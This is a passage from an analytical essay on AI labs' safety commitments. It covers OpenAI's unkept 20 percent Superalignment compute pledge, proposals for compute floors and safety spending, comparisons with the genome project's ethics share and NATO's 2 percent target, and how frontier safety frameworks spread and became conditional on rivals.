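| 5% of the 2023 pool, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 pool for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The pledge amounts to 300 units of compute over four years under the first reading and 20 under each of the last two. If total compute tripled each year instead of doubling, the share pledged under the second reading would fall to 0.7 percent by the fourth year.

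"Secured" is vague too. It could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips OpenAI had ordered for later years. Including those orders would make the pool larger, and the pledged amount would shrink more slowly as a share of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI did not publish the size of the pool. A 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, put the promised fifth at potentially more than $1 billion. OpenAI has since committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the company. That averages $175 billion a year, and $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of that yearly average.

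The qualification was easy to drop when restating the pledge. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything it would acquire until 2027. OpenAI may have dropped the qualification too. In May 2026, a service that tracks company policies recorded the phrase "committing 20% of our compute" on an OpenAI safety page, according to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*.

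### What the team got

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman was back within days. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team carried on under Leike. In December it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported. He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. (Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, put the end of the team in late 2024 when she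 testified in a 2026 trial, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but the reports from May 2024 are more likely to have the date right.)

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the pledge. Researchers could also ask for extra processors between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to one source, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the fourth year.

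Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman's job, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the fight can't be the whole explanation. Sutskever's absence probably still hurt the team, because the sources thought he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

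These accounts come from people on or near the team, most of them anonymous. Some may have spoken to both outlets, so the ten sources may be fewer than ten people. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which explains their anonymity but makes their claims harder to check. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In the *New Yorker* passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work, but the passage gives no other figure for the team's share.

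### OpenAI's replies

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike on X and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model, but they emphasized testing models under development much more than finding ways to make far more powerful ones safe. Later that month, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on its projects, with Altman as a member, Fortune (2024) reported.

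In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to put 20 percent of its computing resources into safety research. If so, they wanted to know how, and if not, what percentage it was spending.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on July 31, 2024 that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. He did not say how much it had used so far. Altman posted a similar statement, which LatestLY reproduced, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

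Kwon kept the reference to resources that OpenAI "had secured", so his version still applied to the 2023 pool. Altman's version referred to the announcement of the previous July but left out the limit to compute already secured, so readers could take it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* then changed the minimum to a maximum by replacing "at least" with "up to 20%".

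### A broken promise or a loose one?

The original post partly supports OpenAI's defence. The second version of the pledge allowed for several teams, and in July 2023 Leike himself told Filan that the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". An X user who proposed a correction to Altman's statement therefore went too far in saying that OpenAI had promised the compute specifically to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024).

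But "safety efforts across the entire company" is broader than either version. In 2023, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make products like ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it could meet the pledge without giving superintelligence alignment any more compute.

The schedule is a better defence. Using the illustrative numbers above, 1 to 2 percent of first-year compute is 1 or 2 units, far below the 20 units of the most generous fixed-pool reading and well below the 5 units of an even spread. But it doesn't violate a pledge that leaves most of the spending to the final year, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI would then owe another 18 or 19 units, a little over 2 percent of its compute in year four. It could settle the argument by spending that small share and publishing the result.

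Murati's reported remark is hard to reconcile with this defence. If the commitment had never been realistic, the team was not simply waiting for its turn. The defence is weak even without that remark, because managers were refusing requests from a team that had far less compute than any natural reading of the promise implied, and they gave it no date by which it would get more. The company-wide interpretation also seems to have appeared only after the team was gone. OpenAI may yet satisfy the most lenient reading, but the evidence suggests that it broke the promise its researchers thought it had made.

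### What it cost OpenAI

The clearest loss was of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August. Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman. This is one former employee's count. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, so the missing compute was at most one of several causes. Still, Leike told the *New Yorker* that the Superalignment project had been "a pretty effective retention tool", a benefit OpenAI lost within a year.

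There is little sign that the shortfall hurt OpenAI commercially. Around the time of the senators' inquiry, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, up 74 percent from earlier in the year, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns*. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI might have grown as fast or faster if it had kept the pledge, but investors and customers didn't treat the shortfall as a reason to leave.

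The political and legal consequences were also mild. The senators received a letter that gave no figure, and no law required OpenAI to say more. The closed safety teams came up again in court in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), but the jury ruled for OpenAI. The case was not about the compute pledge, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept it.

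### Why it didn't become a norm

No other leading lab is known to have matched the pledge. (A separate 20 percent figure from 2026 refers to monitoring overhead.) In the threshold model, OpenAI was the lab that moves without waiting for the others, and no other lab had a threshold low enough to follow. The pledge was also a poor example to copy. In the table above, a lab that took the headline literally and gave safety 20 percent of all its compute would have devoted 15 times as large a share of its compute to safety as OpenAI would have by spreading the 2023 pool evenly.

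The pledge needed more detail for rivals to copy it and outsiders to check it. OpenAI could have published the size of the 2023 compute pool in chip-hours, promised to spend at least a quarter of the pledged total each year, and listed which projects counted. An auditor could then have reported the result every July, and other labs could have known by the summer of 2024 whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge. Later proposals for compute floors need to specify the same details.

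Without an auditor, only OpenAI's own employees could check whether the company was keeping its pledge, and they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reported that departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose their vested equity. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares. The company dropped it in 2024. Until then, employees who wanted to tell the public that the team was getting less than the promised 20 percent had to consider that they might lose their equity.

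The pledge also had no penalty for breaking it. The people most willing to enforce it could do so only by leaving, which made it easier for OpenAI to spend the compute on something else. Leike's resignation left the team without either of its leaders, and OpenAI closed it within days.

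## Proposals to give safety a fixed share

OpenAI chose its own 20 percent share of compute for safety and reinterpreted it when people asked questions. Researchers have since proposed shares that would apply to every large lab, some of which outside auditors would check. They disagree about how big the share should be and who should give up the compute.

### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others that *Science* published in May 2024, proposed the best-known figure. It called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

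They argued that far too little AI research concerned safety, citing estimates of only 1 to 3 percent of publications. Training bigger models would not solve the open problems, some of which might need breakthroughs. Without those breakthroughs, a developer would have to either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind rivals willing to take that risk. They also thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

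These reasons support spending more, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The only explanation for the number is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". A third is only loosely comparable, because a lab that spent the rest on capability research would still spend twice as much on capability as on safety. A wide range of work is also eligible, including reducing bias and making models more reliable, which many companies already do for commercial reasons.

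Still, a third would be a large increase. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Six percent of the company's estimated $5.9 billion in research and internal compute for the first half of that year would be about $360 million, and a third would be nearly $2 billion.

### Compute floors

A compute floor is a rule that a lab must devote at least a set share of its compute to a particular use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is the most detailed proposal and has one floor for customers and another for safety. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it in about a week, after more than 1,000 lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development.

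The customer floor would require each lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers. The lab would keep earning money but could not use those chips to develop its next model. It would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do part of the development for it. Auditors with roughly the access of a trusted employee would check that the customer use was real.

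The safety floor would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough that the regulator could tolerate a lab spending all of it on capability research. The lab would publish the results of everything it ran on this compute. It would also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure the lab still published any capability advances. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, the regulator would raise the floor to about 25 percent.

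If labs must publish the results of research done with the reserved compute, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A lab that used the compute to make its models more powerful would fund the whole experiment and give its competitors the results.

The table applies both floors in full to the invented lab from the first section, which spends $10 billion a year on compute.

| Billions of dollars a year | Today | With both floors |
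|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Safety research | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Capability research | 5.4 | 0.5 |

Under AI Futures Project's proposal, safety compute roughly quadruples, but capability research changes more, falling by about 91 percent. This is intentional, because the group wants to slow development sharply from about the point where AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts put that point between 2027 and 2030.

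The opening 5 percent share would be much easier to meet. The invented lab already gives safety 6 percent of its total compute, so it would only have to publish more. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is around 4 percent of its total compute, so it would need to add about one percentage point.

AI Futures Project admits that under the publication rule, the reserved compute may go to research on less relevant systems, because a lab won't want to use its best production code in experiments that it must publish. Auditors could instead check that the work is about safety and estimate how much any capability insights are worth to the lab, but that would bring back the judgment calls that publication avoids.

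A constant share also provides most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety research. It therefore prefers a limit on assessed risk as a long-run rule, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. But it acknowledges that a government could abuse such a limit more easily than a compute share to punish a company it disliked, because the limit depends on assessors' opinions and compute shares are easier to check.

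### Moving resources only when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, proposes thresholds instead of a standing share. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers and building new applications, or to research on model safety and society's defences.

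The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines in advance. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to keep the companies commercially viable while they change course. The institute does not claim that AI research has reached the point where anyone should carry out such a plan.

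A floor costs labs money even if the danger never appears, while this plan costs very little until a lab crosses a threshold. But somebody has to notice the crossing in time, and the institute warns that capabilities could accelerate quickly and with limited warning. It asks labs to reveal how they divide their compute but advises against forcing them to, so a regulator might have to order a reallocation without knowing how a lab was using its chips. The institute also recommends placing government staff inside the labs, which would reduce that problem.

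AI Futures Project would instead pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, partly so that labs and auditors learn how to run one before they need it.

### Who gives up the compute

A lab that gives safety research a larger share of its compute has less for other uses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the lab gives them 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work.

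If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to learn before each dangerous capability level arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each level and everyone waits longer for the finished system.

The cost of that wait depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use once development ends. In Gan's baseline, if they could use more than 63.5 percent, finishing late is expensive, and the compute for extra safety work should come from the customers' share alone. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

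Gan lets the regulator sacrifice 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Sacrificing a constant amount raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the regulator makes the same total sacrifice early, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 51 percent.

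This fits poorly with fixed shares, and even less well with a floor that rises from 5 to 25 percent. AI Futures Project starts low because auditors need practice, whereas Gan assumes the regulator can already observe and enforce every allocation. The conflict mostly disappears if the floor reaches 25 percent before the dangerous period begins.

The 75 percent starting risk is an input that Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project proposal. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the early-spending policy reduces the risk to 14 percent. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 − *e*^(−*H*). For both starting risks, the policy cuts *H* by about 48 percent, which is more informative than either final probability.

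It isn't an independent estimate, though, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another judgment from the same example, that caution could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when development does. When Gan lets the danger continue, a constant customer-funded share leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's advice on whether compute for safety should come from capability research or customer service depends on the lab, but not on the starting risk. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from there, regardless of how much customers could use. Anthropic kept an estimated 66 percent of its compute for itself in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could be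 above or below 64 percent. If extra service loses its value to customers much faster than Gan assumes, the compute should come from capability research at any lab.

### What society should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones bases spending on the potential harm rather than on a budget. His key input is the value US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

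Jones's model has people choose what share of income, *s*, to spend before a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is about 180 times yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending a little under 2 percent of GDP would be worthwhile.

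The full baseline assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average is 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations, the result is zero, generally because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. These calculations place no value on future generations.

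These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, look too high given its inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than later ones, but even they return less than they cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending against ten years of income and the value of life against one year. Putting both on the same basis has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5 percent risk would be the answer for a 5 percent risk. A 1 percent risk would justify no spending unless future generations counted too. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent,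 depending on the question. Anyone who accepts that estimate still has a case for spending several percent of GDP.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that a large share is justified. It estimates that society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even using the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. However, this assumes that the money buys complete safety. The baseline also assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, so a catastrophe would destroy far more than it would under slower growth.

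Neither figure translates into a share of a lab's budget. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than eight times OpenAI's total costs in 2025. No lab could pay that, and since most of the harm would fall on other people, no lab has a commercial reason to try. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Relabelling, waste and scarce researchers

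The cheapest way for a lab to meet a quota is to rename work it already does. The hypothetical lab would need another $1.4 billion to bring safety up to a third of its research compute, and it could cover much of that by reclassifying experiments that make models more reliable. The publication rule is the best answer so far because it discourages labs from labelling capability research as safety work, a safeguard that the call for a one-third share lacks.

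A quota can also waste money, since it rises with the lab's budget whether or not the danger does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for computer security in 2002. Under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects, and often much less, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. By that rule, the hypothetical lab's $1.2 billion of safety spending makes sense only if the lab would otherwise expect to lose more than $3.2 billion a year.

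How much spending this limit allows depends on whose losses count. A 1 percent yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which would allow up to $3.7 billion of spending. Others would bear most of that damage, so a lab counting only its own losses would spend much less. The objection is therefore stronger against the size of a particular quota than against having one.

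Good safety researchers are harder to get than chips. The invented lab's 400 safety staff have $1.5 million of compute each, and the full floor would give them $6.25 million each. Some would surely run experiments that weren't worth running. Gan assumes sharply diminishing returns of this kind, so that doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster. Labs could use the compute without hiring, though. Monitoring models takes many chips and fewer people, and AI Futures Project would let labs donate compute to outside safety nonprofits. Raising the floor in stages would also leave time to train people.

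Even well-intentioned safety spending may not make anything safer. A lab could meet its quota honestly and learn little, or find a training method that also makes its models more powerful. Gan's model suggests the second problem matters more for a regulator who must fix shares in advance. The best constant share is within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve when safety work doesn't advance capability, but the gap can reach 5.9 points when it does. AI Futures Project would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the floors, which requires tests that labs can't easily game.

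### The genome project's ethics share

In 1988, James Watson, the first head of the US National Institutes of Health's genome effort, answered a reporter's question by announcing that 3 to 5 percent of the budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. He had consulted nobody and had not calculated the figure. Official studies had already raised concerns about these effects, however, and the Human Genome Project needed billions of dollars from Congress. Congress then wrote a fixed share into the project's funding legislation, at first 3 percent and later 5.

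The U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* records that the department and the National Institutes of Health spent 3 to 5 percent of their yearly genome budgets on studying these issues, creating what was then the world's largest bioethics programme. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion, so that share comes to $90 million to $150 million. Researchers studied genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, and the use of genetic tests in medicine. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* also lists a CD-ROM course for medical professionals, students and policymakers.

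The programme also gained influence. Hoke's *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* described growing interest from policymakers as the first hard results came in. Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* reported that a growing number of biomedical institutions followed the programme's lead by setting up their own ethics committees. The set-aside thus helped spread the practice to organisations that were not legally required to adopt it.

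Critics wanted the programme to do more than fund research. Benowitz reported that Paul Billings of Stanford thought it had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". The programme could fund research on genetic discrimination but could not forbid it. Congress did not pass a general law against such discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, five years after the project finished.

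Steady funding for the Human Genome Project's ethics programme helped build a research field, which suggests that a fixed share for safety could ease the shortage of safety researchers. The programme is weaker evidence that rival companies would keep to a share, because two federal agencies controlled the project's budget, and the programme took only a few percent of it and had no power to delay the sequencing. A 25 percent safety floor would take far more from the researchers competing for the same money.

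### NATO's 2 percent

NATO's spending guideline is closer to the labs' situation, because each member decides its own budget and benefits when the others spend more. Defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend at least 2 percent of GDP on defence, but most didn't. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, members below that level promised to "aim to move towards" it within a decade.

NATO's annual reports give these counts of members at or above 2 percent. The 2025 count is an estimate from August of that year, and NATO has since revised some of the earlier counts.

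| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 22 | all |

Three years after the pledge, only one more country met the guideline than at the start. The number then rose while Donald Trump was publicly berating allies for underspending and casting doubt on whether America would defend them. The pandemic contributed to the 2020 peak by shrinking economies, which raised defence spending as a share of GDP. The number fell again when those economies recovered.

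The big jump followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with a delay because budgets and weapons orders take time. Trump's return to office in 2025 added pressure. Fear of Russia and of losing American protection probably caused most of the increase. The guideline gave the pressure a definite target, because everyone knew the number and a yearly table showed who had missed it.

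In June 2025, the NATO allies agreed to reach 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related spending such as infrastructure, cyber defence and the arms industry. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with about 2.1 percent.

Governments have also met the target partly through accounting. NATO counts military pensions as defence spending, for example. In 2016, the British parliament's defence committee found that the United Kingdom had reached 2 percent only by counting items it had previously left out, including war pensions, although NATO's rules allowed this. The new 1.5 percent category makes such accounting even easier. Italian politicians suggested that a planned bridge to Sicily could count towards that category.

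An AI lab facing a safety quota would also be tempted to meet it by changing what it counts as safety spending, and at present it would face less scrutiny. NATO applies a common definition of defence spending to its members' accounts and publishes the results every year, so a parliamentary committee could work out what Britain had changed in its accounting.

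## How frontier safety frameworks spread, loosened and entered law

Rules that set aside a fixed share of resources for safety remain proposals, but most leading labs have adopted frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, if a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab must add certain protections before releasing it. The cost of complying therefore depends on what the lab's models can do, whatever its budget. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of companies with a framework grew from one to about a dozen. Labs then made their costliest promises conditional on what rivals did, while governments made publishing a framework compulsory.

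### From one lab to an industry

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The company hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies and that these would later shape laws.

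OpenAI was next to announce a framework. Its update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023 announced a team and a forthcoming Preparedness Framework, the first version of which is dated December 18 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI could have been imitating others or responding to government pressure, since British ministers had asked the leading labs to set out their safety policies before the summit.

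In a post looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the next government summit opened in Seoul, and the summit explains that timing better than Anthropic's example does.

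At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Cohere, Mistral, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The other three were Meta, xAI and Inflection AI. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

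The signatories promised to define intolerable levels of severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to this work, but gave no figure. There was already reason to doubt such promises. Four major developers had agreed at the 2023 summit to let the UK test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three had yet to provide access.

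The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before it, and xAI released a draft, which it completed that August. The governments' deadline probably explains this timing. Mistral and Zhipu had signed but missed the deadline, and DeepSeek had never signed.

The clearest evidence of imitation is in the frameworks' contents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those introduced six months earlier in Anthropic's updated policy. In another footnote, it credits Meta's framework, then about two months old, with informing its criteria for which capabilities to track.

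The public record contains much less evidence of pressure from staff than from governments and rivals. OpenAI's safety researchers made their complaints public in May 2024, five months after the company published its first framework, and those complaints were largely about compute. Staff may still have argued for frameworks in private.

### What a framework makes a lab pay for

The first cost is testing, because a lab has to find out what a model could do in the hands of a determined user. Testers try to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation, which takes researchers, compute and sometimes laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial to learn whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

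Once a model crosses a threshold, the lab also pays for safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, mainly to guard against people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around the protections, and it must secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

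Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds several kinds of work inside the company. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The policy can also delay a model that is ready before its safeguards are.

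The first version of Anthropic's policy came closest to setting a level of spending, because its testing method included using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because specific methods can go out of date, and replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort expected of a real adversary. The change makes sense for testers, since 1 percent could be far too little for one model and wasteful for another. But an auditor could have checked the old figure, and someone now has to judge how hard an adversary would try. The current policy makes one officer responsible for overseeing the "allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

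Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance with the first version of its policy and reported small shortfalls. Some tests finished three days late, some lacked basic elicitation techniques, and one set was not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Outsiders could assess that reasoning only because Anthropic published the shortfalls.

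### How the promises became conditional

The frameworks had escape clauses from early on. Anthropic's first version allowed the company to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

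In April 2025, OpenAI gave the idea its own section in its safety framework. If a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

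These conditions limit how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a reckless competitor at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, and so could a third lab that started at 8 and had the same clause. Neither could go below the reckless lab, but both would have given up half their protection because of it. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

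Critics also doubted the rest of OpenAI's revised framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called its structure more sensible than the old one's, but objected that it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at OpenAI, said automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

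Anthropic made the larger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and withdrew its promise to pause alone. Version 3.4 keeps that structure and states when Anthropic would adjust to its rivals. In the table, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

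| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
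| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close or ahead, and its protections are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two companies' policies. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the last row could apply much of the time. Anthropic keeps some promises regardless, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It can also pause whenever it thinks that wise, and the policy has stated this more clearly since April 2026.

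### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, but the results didn't clearly show that they were dangerous, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections that Anthropic expected later models to need. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

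The problem behind these is the one in the two-lab game. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic had first presented an unconditional policy with clear lines for when it would stop, so making it conditional on other companies' commitments was a "massive" change. The commenter said Anthropic could have made the policy conditional from the start.

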